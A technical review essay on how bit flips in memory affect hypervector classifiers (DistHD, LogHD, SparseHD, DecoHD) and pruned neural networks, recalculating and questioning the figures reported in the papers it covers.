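Wang, Huang and Imani (2023), in *DistHD*, varied length and precision together. Their training method identifies components that draw inputs towards the wrong class and replaces the random vectors that generate them. They tested it on five datasets, flipping between 1% and 15% of the bits in the stored model. Four of the combinations they report use 4,000 bits per prototype, so they can be compared at equal memory.

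| Components | Bits each | Loss at 1% flips | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5.9% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.6% | 6.9% | 12.7% | 15.9% |
| 500 | 8 | 3.6% | 13.7% | 18.3% | 22.9% |

For a fixed amount of memory, hypervector classifiers with many low-precision components lose far less accuracy to bit flips than those with a few high-precision ones. When 10% of bits are flipped, cutting 8-bit prototypes from 4,000 components to 500 raises the accuracy loss from 12.8% to 18.3%, while keeping 4,000 components and reducing precision from 8 bits to 1 lowers it to 3.1%.

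The effect of length is weaker here than the margin formula suggests. If margins are spread evenly just above zero, the share of inputs that flips move to a rival class is proportional to the noise, and so to 1/√D. An eightfold increase in D should then cut the loss by a factor of 2.8, but with one-bit components the loss fell only from 5.4% to 3.1%. *Adaptive Neural Recovery for Highly Robust Brain-like Representation* (Poduval, Ni and colleagues, 2022) reports a stronger effect on motion-sensor data, where doubling D from 5,000 to 10,000 cut the loss at 10% flips from 3.1% to 1.7%. Margins probably change with D in ways that depend on the training method.

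### Flips in the encoded input

*Laplace-HDC* (Pourmand, Whiting and colleagues, 2024) flipped bits in the encoded input rather than in the prototypes. It used photographs of clothing from FashionMNIST, hypervectors of about 10,000 bits, and prototypes trained by gradual adjustment instead of simple summing. Accuracy was roughly 84% without flips and stayed above 80% until about 25% of the bits had flipped.

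Flipping bits in the input can be milder than flipping bits in the prototypes, because an input flip affects the margin only at positions where the two prototypes differ. If they differ in a fraction h of positions, the variance of the margin is 16hp(1 − p)/D instead of 8p(1 − p)/D. These variances are equal for unrelated prototypes, where h = 0.5. For the digit prototypes that Thomann and colleagues built, h averaged 0.21, so input flips would cause less than half the variance that prototype flips would.

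The encoder also has to be stored, and the *Laplace-HDC* encoder could be very sensitive to flips. It keeps one hypervector for each shade of grey, shifts a copy for each of the image's 784 pixels, and multiplies them all together. Every component of the result is therefore a product of 784 stored bits, and an odd number of flips among them reverses it. If each stored bit flips with probability p, the component is wrong with probability

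(1 − (1 − 2p)⁷⁸⁴) / 2

This reaches 25% at p = 0.0004 and 40% at p = 0.001. An encoder that adds up the pixels' contributions avoids this problem because one flipped bit changes only one of 784 votes.

### Hardware error rates that are not bit error rates

Thomann and colleagues report that hypervector classifiers work with error probabilities of up to 39%, which is the chance of misreading the Hamming distance for a block of bits, not the share of wrong bits. They simulated a memory that splits each prototype into blocks of up to 25 bits and measures Hamming distance directly. Each mismatched bit in a block drains charge from a shared wire, so more mismatches discharge the wire faster, and the discharge time indicates the distance. Small differences between transistors alter the timing and cause misreadings, most of which are off by just one.

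These errors add much less noise than flipping 39% of the bits would. A 10,000-bit prototype has 667 blocks of 15 bits. If 39% of the blocks are off by one, up or down at random, the total distance has a standard deviation of about 16 bits. Random flips produce the same spread when p is just under 3%, and they also shrink the margin. The small drop in language recognition accuracy, at most 0.45%, is therefore unsurprising. Lowering the supply voltage from 1.0 to 0.5 volts cut the energy per comparison to about a sixth, with only small losses in accuracy.

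The same study found that a newer type of memory cell, the ferroelectric transistor, gave the wrong distance in up to 78% of cases and reduced accuracy more than ordinary cells did. Using seven copies of the memory and taking the median distance brought the average accuracy loss to within 0.03% of the loss with ordinary cells.

Rahimi and colleagues describe a physical chip that told pairs of languages apart with 98% accuracy although 78% of its hypervector outputs were stuck at 0 or 1. Roughly half of the stuck outputs would still be correct by chance. If the same outputs were also stuck during training, they would match equally well for every language, so the fault would have the same effect as shortening the hypervector to 22% of its original components, without adding noise.

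### The neural networks used for comparison

Wang and colleagues report that their classifier is 12.9 times as robust as a neural network with 8-bit weights. This figure is the ratio of average losses over the five error rates, 21.1% for the network and 1.6% for the classifier with 4,000 one-bit components. With 8-bit components, the 4,000-component classifier lost 8.1% on average, making it 2.6 times as robust as the network. Most of the reported advantage therefore comes from using one-bit values. Wang and colleagues also highlight an eightfold reduction in length, but this requires cutting the classifier to 500 components, where the one-bit version is 5.6 times as robust as the network.

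Poduval and colleagues likewise used one-bit hypervectors and an 8-bit network. With 10% of bits flipped at random, the hypervector classifier's accuracy fell by 2.7%, AdaBoost's by 7.3%, the support vector machine's by 16.1% and the network's by 26.2%. When the flips hit only the most significant bits, the network's loss rose to 68.1%, while the hypervector classifier's loss barely changed.

They also devised a way to repair damaged prototypes without a clean copy. When the classifier is confident about an input, it divides the hypervectors into chunks and checks whether each chunk alone would give the same answer. If a chunk gives a different answer, the classifier copies some randomly chosen bits from the encoded input into that chunk of the winning prototype. With 10% of bits flipped, this cut the accuracy loss to between 0.26% and 0.53%, depending on the dataset.

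The comparison in *MIMHD* is less reliable. Kazemi and colleagues took their network figures from an earlier hypervector paper, *OnlineHD*, and give losses of 9.4% at 2% flips and 40.0% at 10%. Poduval and colleagues list the same two losses but put the 40.0% at 15% flips, with a loss of 26.4% at 10%, so one of the papers may have misplaced a figure. Kazemi and colleagues also say these losses are for floating-point networks, which is hard to believe because the floating-point networks of Bacellar and colleagues were already at chance near p = 0.00001.

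None of these three papers describes training or coding to make the neural network tolerate flips. Such methods existed by 2021, and on MNIST digits a heavily damaged network trained to tolerate flips was more accurate than intact hypervector classifiers. With a fifth of its bits flipped, the clipped network that Stutz and colleagues trained with flips misclassified 0.94% of the digits. Without flips, the best one-bit hypervector classifier that Pourmand and colleagues tested misclassified 4.8%, and the standard version 17.9%.

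Hypervector classifiers could still be the better choice when memory is scarce. Ten prototypes with 10,000 one-bit components each take up about 12 KiB. But if an image encoder stores a separate 10,000-bit hypervector for each of 784 pixels, those hypervectors take up about 78 times as much memory as the prototypes. A fair comparison would count that memory, expose it to bit flips and give a robustly trained network the same total number of bits.

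Two papers on compressed hypervector models add some evidence, but they compare their models with other hypervector methods. *DecoHD* (2025) reports higher accuracy under flips than *OnlineHD*, with 10,000 components stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers. *LogHD* (2025) varies length and precision within fixed memory budgets on motion-sensor data. As in the *DistHD* results, more precise components made short hypervectors more sensitive to flips, although they improved accuracy when no bits flipped.

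## Compressing hypervector models: fewer vectors or shorter ones

A hypervector classifier with C classes stores C prototypes of D components each, so a designer can shrink it by reducing either number. In *SparseHD*, Imani, Salamat and colleagues (2019) shortened the prototypes by dropping some of their components. In *LogHD*, Sanggeon Yun and colleagues instead kept all the components and stored fewer vectors, arguing that noise from bit flips averages out better over a long vector. The drawback is that several classes then have to share each stored vector.

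### SparseHD: dropping components

The University of California's *Algorithm-Hardware Co-Optimization For Efficient High-Dimensional Computing*, a licensing notice for SparseHD, describes two ways of choosing what to drop. The dimension-wise method finds positions where all the prototypes have nearly the same value and removes them from every prototype, because they add about the same amount to each class's score. The class-wise method removes values close to zero from each prototype separately, so the hardware needs a separate record of positions for every class.

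Retraining then recovers some of the lost accuracy. In the SparseHD patent, *Methods of providing trained hyperdimensional machine learning models* (Khaleghi, Rosing and colleagues, 2026), when the shortened model misclassifies a training example, the program subtracts that example's hypervector from the wrong prototype and adds it to the right one.

Accuracy depends on which components are kept. In the developers' tests on ISOLET, a dataset of spoken letters, dropping 90% of the components reduced accuracy by 2.1% with the dimension-wise method and by 1.1% with the class-wise one. Across four tasks, models built with 1,000 components from the start were on average 6.1% less accurate than dimension-wise models cut from 10,000 to 1,000.

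### LogHD: storing mixtures of classes

LogHD stores weighted sums of prototypes, called bundles. A bundle resembles every prototype in it, just as a prototype resembles its training examples. An input's similarity to a bundle therefore indicates whether the bundle includes the prototype for the input's class, and its similarities to several bundles can together identify the class.

Each class has a code of n symbols, which run from 0 to k − 1. There are kⁿ such codes, so C classes need at least log_k C bundles, rounded up. The method works as follows:

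1. Add up the encoded training examples of each class c and scale the sum to length 1. The result is the prototype H_c.
2. Give each class a different code. The program picks one code at a time, choosing whichever keeps the total weight in the fullest bundle lowest.
3. Build each bundle M_j by adding up all the prototypes, each multiplied by the jth symbol of its code divided by k − 1. With k = 2, a class is either in a bundle or not. With k = 3, it can also be in at half weight.
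4. Measure the similarity of every training example to each of the n bundles. These n numbers are the example's activations, and their average over a class is the class's activation profile, P_c.
5. Refine the bundles. For each training example with hypervector q and activation A_j, replace M_j with M_j + η(τ_j − A_j)q. The target τ_j runs from −1 for symbol 0 to +1 for symbol k − 1, and the step size η is 0.0003. The experiments repeated this for 100 passes over the training data.
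6. To classify an input, compute its activations and choose the class whose profile is nearest, meaning the one with the smallest (A₁ − P_c1)² + … + (Aₙ − P_cn)².

The published algorithm computes the profiles before refinement and never updates them, even though refinement changes the activations. A working program would presumably recompute them.

### Five bundles for 26 letters

ISOLET has 26 classes, one for each letter. With k = 2, five bundles are enough, because five binary symbols give 32 codes. At D = 10,000, LogHD stores 50,000 components instead of 260,000, or 19% of the original memory, plus 130 numbers for the profiles. With the same memory, SparseHD can keep about 1,920 components per class. Since similarity noise is proportional to 1/√D, SparseHD's noise is about 2.3 times as large as it would be with all 10,000 components.

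The benefit depends on the number of classes, as the four datasets in the experiments show.

| Dataset | Classes | Bundles, k = 2 | Memory | SparseHD's noise relative to LogHD's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISOLET, spoken letters | 26 | 5 | 19% | 2.3 |
| UCIHAR, phone motion sensors | 12 | 4 | 33% | 1.7 |
| PAMAP2, body motion sensors | 5 | 3 | 60% | 1.3 |
| PAGE, parts of a printed page | 5 | 3 | 60% | 1.3 |

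The noise ratio overstates SparseHD's disadvantage if SparseHD drops the positions that least help to separate the classes. A position where all the prototypes agree does not help at all, but its bits can still flip. Keeping 19% of the positions reduces the total noise in a score to 44% of its original value. If those positions hold more than 44% of the original margin, the shortened model tolerates flips better than the full one.

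Mixing classes narrows LogHD's margins. For 26 classes, the set of codes with the fewest 1s consists of those with at most three 1s, which puts 11 classes in each bundle. If all components are single bits and the prototypes are unrelated, the majority vote of 11 prototypes matches each of them in only 62% of positions, a similarity of about 0.25. An input's similarity to a bundle containing its class is therefore about a quarter of its similarity to its own prototype.

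For example, suppose an input has a similarity of 0.25 to its own prototype and 0 to the others, and p = 0.1. SparseHD compares two prototypes, while LogHD checks whether the activation is closer to the value for classes in the bundle or the value for classes outside it.

| Model | Distance from a wrong decision | Standard deviation | Distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseHD, 1,923 components | 0.200 | 0.019 | 10.3 |
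| LogHD before refinement | 0.018 | 0.006 | 3.1 |
| LogHD with idealized refinement | 0.031 | 0.006 | 5.2 |

Before refinement, the activation is 0.062 for a class in the bundle and 0 for one outside it, so the boundary is at 0.031. Flips shrink the 0.062 activation to 0.049 on average but don't move the boundary. In idealized refinement, each bundle adds the prototypes of its own classes and subtracts all the others. The activations are then about 0.039 and −0.039, and the boundary moves to 0, where shrinkage alone cannot change the decision.

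In this simplified model, mixing the classes hurts LogHD more than its extra length helps. SparseHD's distance in standard deviations is about √(πn/4) times LogHD's even after refinement, or 2.0 times for five bundles, regardless of D and p.

Real prototypes are related, however, and this could reverse the result. Prototypes for different letters have much in common, and the bits that store the common part can flip even though they don't help separate the classes. Refinement can remove that part from the bundles. SparseHD also removes some of it by dropping positions where the prototypes agree. Yun and colleagues leave open how bundling affects the number of classes the vectors can keep apart, and list the lack of a formal theory as a limitation.

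The codes could also be better. At most 16 five-bit codes can all differ from one another in two or more places, so with 26 classes, some pairs differ in just one place and only one bundle separates them. With a sixth bundle, every pair could differ in at least two places, and the model would use 23% of the original memory instead of 19%. Yun and colleagues found that one or two extra bundles often bring a small but reliable gain in accuracy. Their method of choosing codes balances the load on the bundles but doesn't account for how far apart the codes are.

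### Results at equal memory

Yun and colleagues trained all the models with 32-bit floating-point numbers and then quantized them to 1, 2, 4 or 8 bits. They flipped bits in the stored model before each test and left the test inputs intact. For SparseHD, they used the dimension-wise method and flipped bits only in the components it kept. For LogHD, they flipped bits in both the bundles and the profiles.

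At equal memory, LogHD maintained a given target accuracy at flip rates about 2.5 to 3 times as high as SparseHD could. SparseHD was competitive without flips but lost accuracy faster as the flip rate rose. LogHD was slightly less accurate than the methods it was compared with in some tests without flips.

LogHD's advantage roughly indicates how much margin it loses by mixing classes. When flips are rare, the tolerable flip rate p is proportional to the length of the vectors times the square of the margin. For ISOLET with k = 2, LogHD's vectors are 5.2 times as long as SparseHD's, so with equal margins LogHD would tolerate 5.2 times the flip rate. Tolerating only 2.5 to 3 times the flip rate would mean that its margins were roughly 70% to 75% as wide as SparseHD's.

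This is much better than the calculation for unrelated prototypes suggests, which is that LogHD would tolerate only about a quarter of SparseHD's flip rate. The difference could come from overlap between real classes or from training. The three methods shared an encoder and training settings, but the paper does not explain how the SparseHD models were retrained. Giving the SparseHD prototypes the same 100 passes of refinement would show how much of the advantage comes from the bundles themselves.

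The paper also does not state how many random flip patterns each result averages over. No other group appears to have published a replication.

### Combining the two methods

A hybrid model stores bundles and drops some of their components. On ISOLET, for example, five bundles at half length would take about 10% of the original memory. Yun and colleagues tested hybrids on that dataset, varying the number of bundles and the share of components dropped.

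At flip rates up to p = 0.2, the hybrid was sometimes more accurate than LogHD alone, but above p = 0.4 it lost accuracy faster. Across the four datasets, its tolerance of flips fell between LogHD's and SparseHD's. It could also fit into budgets too small for LogHD alone.

Accuracy dropped when a few components were pruned, recovered with moderate pruning and fell sharply with heavy pruning. The researchers suggest that light pruning removes useful signal while moderate pruning removes interference between classes. This explanation is odd because SparseHD is designed to remove the least useful positions first. Repeating the test with several trained models would show whether the initial dip is real.

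### Flips in the activation profiles

The profiles are a weak point in LogHD. They make up about 0.3% of the ISOLET model, but each class's profile is just five numbers. Flipping the top bit of one number shifts it by about half its range. At p = 0.1, the chance that at least one of a class's five top bits flips is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, so about 11 of the 26 letters would have a badly damaged profile.

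Longer bundles do not prevent this, but storing nine copies of the profiles and taking a majority vote on each bit would reduce the share of classes with a wrong top bit from 41% to 0.4%. The extra copies would add about 2% to the model's memory. Yun and colleagues left the profiles unprotected, so a practical version of LogHD could be sturdier than the one they tested.

### Accuracy at p = 0.8

Yun and colleagues report some LogHD results at p = 0.8, where they find that larger values of k give higher accuracy when there are few bundles. This is puzzling if p is the probability that each stored bit flips, because an ordinary hypervector classifier tends to do worse than chance once p exceeds 0.5.

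LogHD could recover above p = 0.5, because the flips affect both the activations and the profiles it compares them with. If every bit flips, each activation A becomes −A and each profile P becomes −P. The distance between them is unchanged, so the classifier gives its original answers. Flipping a random 80% of the bits is the same as flipping all of them and then flipping a random 20% back, so accuracy at p = 0.8 should equal accuracy at p = 0.2. Table networks with an even number of layers recover for a similar reason.

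This account also explains the advantage of a larger k. A profile is properly inverted only if all of its n top bits flip, which has a probability of 0.8ⁿ. For the 12 classes of UCIHAR, increasing k from 2 to 3 reduces n from 4 to 3, which raises this probability from 41% to 51%. Yun and colleagues similarly suggest that a larger k helps because fewer activations can be corrupted. They also suggest that the extra symbols allow classes to be distributed more evenly among the bundles.

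The recovery depends on how the program encodes the numbers. Flipping every bit of a two's complement integer w gives −w − 1, which is close to −w. If the profiles' range is not centred on zero, flipping all their bits would not reverse their signs, and the two sides would no longer match.

If bits flip independently, accuracy must fall to the level of guessing at p = 0.5 before it recovers. The paper's discussion mentions neither the fall nor the recovery, and describes LogHD as keeping its accuracy at severe flip rates. That description is hard to reconcile with profiles that are exposed to bit flips, because at p = 0.4 about 92% of the letters in ISOLET would have at least one wrong top bit in their profile.

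The simulation may therefore have used another definition of p. The paper calls p only the "bit-flip probability" and does not point to public code. If p were the chance that a component has exactly one flipped bit, p = 0.8 would be a bit error rate of 0.1 for 8-bit components. If p were the chance that a fault replaces a bit with a random value, half of the faults would change nothing, and p = 0.8 would be a bit error rate of 0.4.

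Accuracy is also a poor measure on PAGE, one of the two datasets in the p = 0.8 test. About 90% of its page blocks are plain text, so a classifier so badly damaged that it always predicts "text" would still be about 90% accurate.

This uncertainty affects the flip rates more than the comparison between LogHD and SparseHD. If the true bit error rate is a fixed fraction of p, LogHD's 2.5- to 3-fold advantage over SparseHD stays the same at any given precision. But the flip rates at which LogHD keeps its accuracy cannot safely be compared with those in other studies.

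### DecoHD: building prototypes from shared parts

*DecoHD*, from the same group, also keeps vectors at full length but builds each class from a small set of shared hypervectors, called channels. With one layer, each class is a weighted sum of channels. With more layers, the program takes one channel from each layer and multiplies them component by component. It does this for every possible combination, and each class is a weighted sum of the products. Two layers of five channels each, for example, store ten hypervectors and produce 25 combinations. Training adjusts the channels and the class weights together.

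Without bit flips, DecoHD was nearly as accurate as *OnlineHD*, a well-trained classifier with a full set of prototypes. With 10,000 components and at most half of OnlineHD's memory, DecoHD was about 0.1% less accurate on average and 5.7% less accurate in the worst case. It also beat SparseHD in six of eight comparisons at that memory limit.

Adding layers sharply reduced accuracy on ISOLET. The memory figures for these models do not match the paper's formula, which counts the channels in every layer plus the class weights.

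| Layers | Reported memory | Memory by the formula | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 39% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 12% | 24% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 8% | 25% | 28.7% |

The reported figures match the channels of a single layer. If the formula is right, the third layer saves no memory and lowers accuracy by another 19 points. The paper's headline reduction of about 97% refers instead to the numbers that training adjusts. Training can adjust only 256 numbers per channel, but a fixed random projection then expands them into the 10,000 components that the classifier uses.

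DecoHD tolerates bit flips better than OnlineHD. Yun and colleagues attribute this to averaging, since combining several channels dilutes an error in any one of them. That makes sense for small errors, but both models used 32-bit floating-point numbers. Flipping the top exponent bit of such a number can cause an enormous error, which averaging ten channels barely reduces.

DecoHD's smaller size could explain the result instead. On ISOLET, a one-layer DecoHD model with ten channels has 100,000 components, while a full set of prototypes has 260,000. At p = 0.00001, an average of 1.0 top exponent bits flip in DecoHD and 2.6 in the full model. The chance that none flip is 37% for DecoHD and 7% for the full model.

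Each of these flips probably does more damage in DecoHD, because a huge value in a shared channel affects the score of every class, while one in an ordinary prototype affects only that class. The test therefore shows that a smaller model can withstand bit flips better at the same p, even if each flip does more damage. It does not show how DecoHD and SparseHD would compare at equal memory, or how either would perform with integers.

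### Memory for the encoder

These savings apply to the stored prototypes, but the encoder can be much larger. DecoHD's encoder multiplies the input by a table of random numbers, with one row per input feature and one column per component. For ISOLET, which has 617 features, the table holds 6.17 million numbers at D = 10,000.

If the classifier stores this table, shortening the vectors saves far more memory than reducing their number. With one bit per number, the encoder and 26 full prototypes take up 6.43 million bits. Replacing the prototypes with five bundles reduces the total to 6.22 million bits, only 3% less. Dimension-wise SparseHD with 1,923 components needs only the matching columns of the table, which reduces the total to 1.24 million bits, 81% less than with the full prototypes.

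In *MEMHD*, Kang, Oh and colleagues (2025) took advantage of this by storing more vectors but making them much shorter. They grouped each class's training examples into clusters and stored a one-bit prototype for each cluster, adding extra prototypes for classes the model often got wrong. On MNIST's handwritten digits, their model with 512 prototypes of 512 components was 1.1% more accurate than the best earlier one-bit hypervector classifier and used 16.2 times less memory.

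The saving comes entirely from the encoder, which shrinks from 10.6 million bits to 0.4 million. The 512 prototypes take up 262,144 bits, more than the 102,400 for ten prototypes of 10,240 components.

Vectors this short are much less protected against flips. At p = 0.1, a margin of 0.05 is 4.7 standard deviations above zero with 10,000 components but only 1.1 with 512. The margins would have to be about 4.4 times as wide to make up for the shorter length. Using several prototypes per class may widen them, because each prototype can be closer to the inputs it represents.

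Alternatively, the hardware could generate the encoder's random numbers from a short stored seed whenever it needs them. The encoder would then take up almost no memory, and LogHD's 81% reduction in prototype memory would apply to nearly the whole model.

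## Pruned networks: damage per flip and damage per stored bit

Studies disagree about whether pruning makes a neural network more or less fragile, in large part because they use different bases of comparison.

Suppose a network occupies 10 million bits, of which 1,000 are critical, meaning that flipping any one of them ruins the classifier. Flipping any other bit does nothing. Pruning shrinks the network to 1 million bits but keeps all the critical ones, so a random flip is now ten times as likely to hit a critical bit. But at a given bit error rate p, a tenth as many bits flip on average, so the expected number of critical flips is still 1,000p.

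| Network | Stored bits | Critical bits | Chance that a flip is critical | Expected critical flips at p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 10 million | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| Pruned, same critical bits | 1 million | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Pruned, 2,000 more bits become critical | 1 million | 3,000 | 0.3% | 0.3 |
| Pruned, half the critical bits removed | 1 million | 500 | 0.05% | 0.05 |

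In the last row, pruning halves the expected number of critical flips, even though each flip is five times as likely to be critical as in the unpruned network.

Real networks have no sharp line between critical and harmless bits. Let T be the sum of the accuracy losses from flipping each of the N stored bits alone. The average damage per flip is T/N, and if each bit flips with a low probability p, the expected loss is about pT. Pruning reduces N, so it raises the damage per flip unless T falls by at least the same proportion.

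### How pruning adds and removes critical bits

Pruning can make surviving weights critical by removing their backups. If two neurons detect the same feature, the network may still classify inputs correctly when a flip disables one of them, but if pruning has already removed one, a flip that disables the other can change the answer.

Pruning can also remove critical bits, because a weight that contributes little can still do great harm when one of its bits flips. *LEAN* (Rahaman and Bhunia, 2026) estimates the damage from flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight by multiplying the change in the weight by its gradient, the rate at which the network's loss changes with that weight. The flip changes the weight by half of the layer's range, however small the weight is. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the most sensitive 1% of weights accounted for 19.5% of the estimated damage, and the next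 8% for most of the rest. Many pruning methods remove the smallest weights, which are not necessarily the least sensitive.

Further training can also reduce the number of sensitive weights without pruning. Rahaman and Bhunia trained nine image models for ten more passes over the data with a penalty on this estimated damage. This cut the number of weights above a fixed damage threshold by a factor of 5 to 13 and changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

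Replacing a 32-bit floating-point weight with zero removes most of the danger from its top exponent bit, even if the zero stays in memory, because all 32 bits are then 0 and the worst single flip changes the value to 2. An integer zero that the hardware still reads from memory is less safe, because flipping its top bit moves the value halfway across the range.

### Single flips in heavily compressed networks

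In *Reliability Analysis of Compressed CNNs*, an early study from Chalmers University of Technology, Ribes, Malek and colleagues measured damage per flip. They compressed two digit classifiers and CaffeNet, a small network for CIFAR-10 photographs. They pruned about 90% of the weights, then clustered the rest, replacing each weight with an index into a short table of shared values called a codebook, and quantized the values to 4 or 8 bits. In each trial they flipped one random bit in a surviving parameter, and they averaged the loss of accuracy over 1,000 trials per layer. They assumed that the codebook had no faults.

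The study's summary reports compression of up to 86 times and accuracy losses of up to 13.56% from one flip, but these figures come from different networks. The network compressed 86 times was a digit classifier, whose worst average loss was 3.13%. CaffeNet, which had the 13.56% loss, was compressed only 41.6 times. Without clustering, the pruned and quantized CaffeNet lost as much as 40.50%. Clustering may have helped because a flipped index can only select another value from the codebook.

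Pruning left CaffeNet with 11.7% of its weights. If every layer kept that share, the ratio of the pruned network's expected loss to the unpruned network's at the same p is 0.117 times the factor by which damage per flip rose.

| CaffeNet layer, 8-bit weights | Loss per flip, unpruned | Loss per flip, pruned | Relative loss at the same p |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 0.36% | 4.66% | 1.5 |
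| Second convolutional | 7.31% | 14.91% | 0.24 |
| Third convolutional | 7.31% | 13.15% | 0.21 |
| Final | 10.39% | 40.50% | 0.46 |

Each flip became more damaging in every layer, but in three of the four, the smaller number of flips would more than offset this. The result for the first layer is uncertain, since pruning may have removed a different share of its weights.

The calculation also counts only the weights. Ribes and colleagues count keeping 11.7% of the weights as an 8.5-fold saving, so their compression ratios appear to leave out the memory needed to record which weights survived. A mask with one bit per original weight would roughly double the memory of the pruned 8-bit network.

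The absolute losses are hard to believe. In experiments by Stutz and colleagues, about 44,000 random flips in an 8-bit CIFAR-10 network added only 1.2 points of error, while in this study a single flip cost an unpruned network several points on average. In one layer of an unpruned digit classifier, random flips appeared to raise accuracy by 0.81% on average, which suggests a problem with the baseline measurement. The study also concludes that floating-point weights tolerate flips better than integer weights, which contradicts most later work. Comparisons between pruned and unpruned networks in the same format are probably more reliable, because the same simulator produced both results.

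With 32-bit floating-point weights, the average accuracy losses were all below 1%. In one digit classifier, they were at most 0.05% before pruning and 0.07% after. If pruning cuts the number of weights tenfold but hardly changes the damage per flip, the pruned network should lose far less accuracy at the same p.

### Segmentation networks for driving

*Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) studies a segmentation network that assigns each pixel of a road scene to a class such as road, road markings or sky. The researchers pruned whole filters, the groups of weights that each produce one output channel. This leaves a smaller ordinary network, with no need to store the positions of the remaining weights. Pruning cut the number of parameters from 31.14 million to 0.31 million, while the overall overlap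 between predicted and true regions fell only from 94.7% to 94.5%.

The researchers flipped one bit at a time and counted the pixels whose predicted class changed. A later paper, *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2025), gives averages for floating-point networks with three activation functions. The sigmoid and the hard sigmoid, a version made of straight lines, limit a neuron's output to between 0 and 1.

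| Activation function | Parameters after pruning | Pixels changed per flip, before | Pixels changed per flip, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 million | 4.21% | 6.16% |
| Sigmoid | 1.38 million | 2.55% | 2.87% |
| Hard sigmoid | 1.47 million | 2.30% | 3.36% |

Part of the increase comes from values between 1 and 2, which turn into NaN when their top exponent bit flips. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance*, explain that pruning raises the share of such values by removing channels whose parameters are mostly close to zero. In the ReLU network, pruning raised that share from 8.1% to 12.7%, and the proportion of pixels changed by a top exponent flip from 35.5% to 51.0%. Even if every additional NaN changed all the pixels, the additional NaNs would account for less than a third of the rise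 in changed pixels. Lost redundancy probably explains much of the remainder. In the sigmoid network, where large errors cannot spread as easily, the rise was much smaller, and additional NaNs could account for about three-quarters of it.

Multiplying these averages by the network's size would not give the expected damage at a given p, because the researchers injected about the same number of flips into each group of parameters, whatever its size, and concentrated on the most important bits. Random flips in memory would land mostly in the largest groups. In the unpruned network, those groups are in the middle layers, which contribute almost nothing to the output.

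A second experiment in the first 2024 paper avoided that problem by injecting between 1 and 2,000 random flips anywhere in the 8-bit versions, with 150 trials for each number. The pruned network did much worse than the unpruned one with the same number of flips. But it has a hundredth as many parameters, so a p that produces 10 flips in the pruned network would produce about 1,000 in the unpruned one. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues note that radiation would hit the smaller network 100 times less often.

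The biases in these 8-bit networks resemble the critical bits in the opening example. A bias is a constant added to a neuron's sum, stored here as a 32-bit integer, and flips in the biases caused nearly all the damage. The 16 convolutional layers that the researchers list as most sensitive had 1,920 biases before pruning and 700 after. Pruning removed a much larger share of the network's other bits, so a random flip is more than 30 times as likely to hit one of these biases in the pruned network. At the same p, however, the expected number of hits falls by almost two-thirds, so the pruned network would do worse only if each hit did more than 2.7 times as much damage as before.

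Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that found compressed networks more resilient. One looked for the highest bit error rate that caused no loss of accuracy, but it ran few trials. The other attributed the benefit of pruning to a smaller circuit and a shorter running time, which give faults less chance to occur. Both results are compatible with each flip doing more damage in a compressed network.

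### Sparse and dense networks of equal size

Bacellar and colleagues compared 32-bit, single-hidden-layer networks that occupied the same amount of memory. They removed between 0% and 99% of the individual weights and counted the storage overhead of the sparse format in each network's size. At equal size, a sparse network can have more neurons than a dense one, but with fewer connections each. Networks with at least 90% of their weights removed consistently kept their accuracy at higher bit error rates than dense ones did.

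Because the networks were the same size, the same number of bits flips on average at any given p. Each flip must therefore have done less damage on average in the sparse networks, unless the experiment injected no faults into part of their memory.

One possible reason is that the sparse networks had fewer top exponent bits. The dense digit network takes up 6.5 million bits. Suppose a sparse network of the same size uses a mask with one bit per possible connection. Each surviving weight, including its share of the mask, then takes up 42 bits if 90% of the weights are missing and 132 bits if 99% are missing.

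| Weights missing | Weights stored in 6.5 million bits | Expected top exponent flips at p = 0.00001 | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 203,530 | 2.0 | 13% |
| 90% | about 155,000 | 1.6 | 21% |
| 99% | about 49,000 | 0.5 | 61% |

Flips in the mask could cancel this advantage, and Bacellar and colleagues do not say whether they injected any there. A format that stores a position number with each weight would also give different figures.

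Having fewer connections may also limit the damage. In a dense digit classifier, a hidden neuron with a huge output affects the scores of all ten classes. If 90% of the output weights are removed, it affects only one class on average. If the remaining weight is negative, the network stops predicting that class, and accuracy falls by only about 10 points. If the weight is positive, the network predicts that class for every image that activates the neuron.

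Bacellar and colleagues explain the result with their variance formula, in which a neuron's error grows with the number of active inputs. But the formula covers only a single neuron, and at equal size the sparse network has more neurons, so the formula alone cannot explain why the whole network is more robust.

### Weights stuck at zero

Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, tested a different kind of fault in a small digit classifier. They trained the classifier on images altered to fool it (adversarial training), pruned up to 80% of its smallest weights, retrained it, and then set a random share of the remaining weights to zero.

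Without faults, accuracy was about 98% at every level of pruning. With 80% of the surviving weights stuck at zero, every network's accuracy was close to chance. At fault rates in between, the results varied widely across the five runs.

| Weights pruned | Accuracy with 40% of survivors stuck at zero | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.4% | 31.1 points |
| 20% | 80.9% | 13.8 points |
| 40% | 93.6% | 1.4 points |
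| 60% | 89.1% | 7.0 points |
| 80% | 72.4% | 17.0 points |

Moderate pruning seems to help, but five runs are too few to establish that when the standard deviation can reach 31 points. Dangarikar and Merkel conclude that pruning had no significant effect. The training method made a clearer difference. Adversarially trained networks lost accuracy at lower fault rates than ordinary ones, and the gap became noticeable above 20% faults. Only the adversarially trained networks were pruned, so the experiment does not show how pruning would affect ordinary ones.

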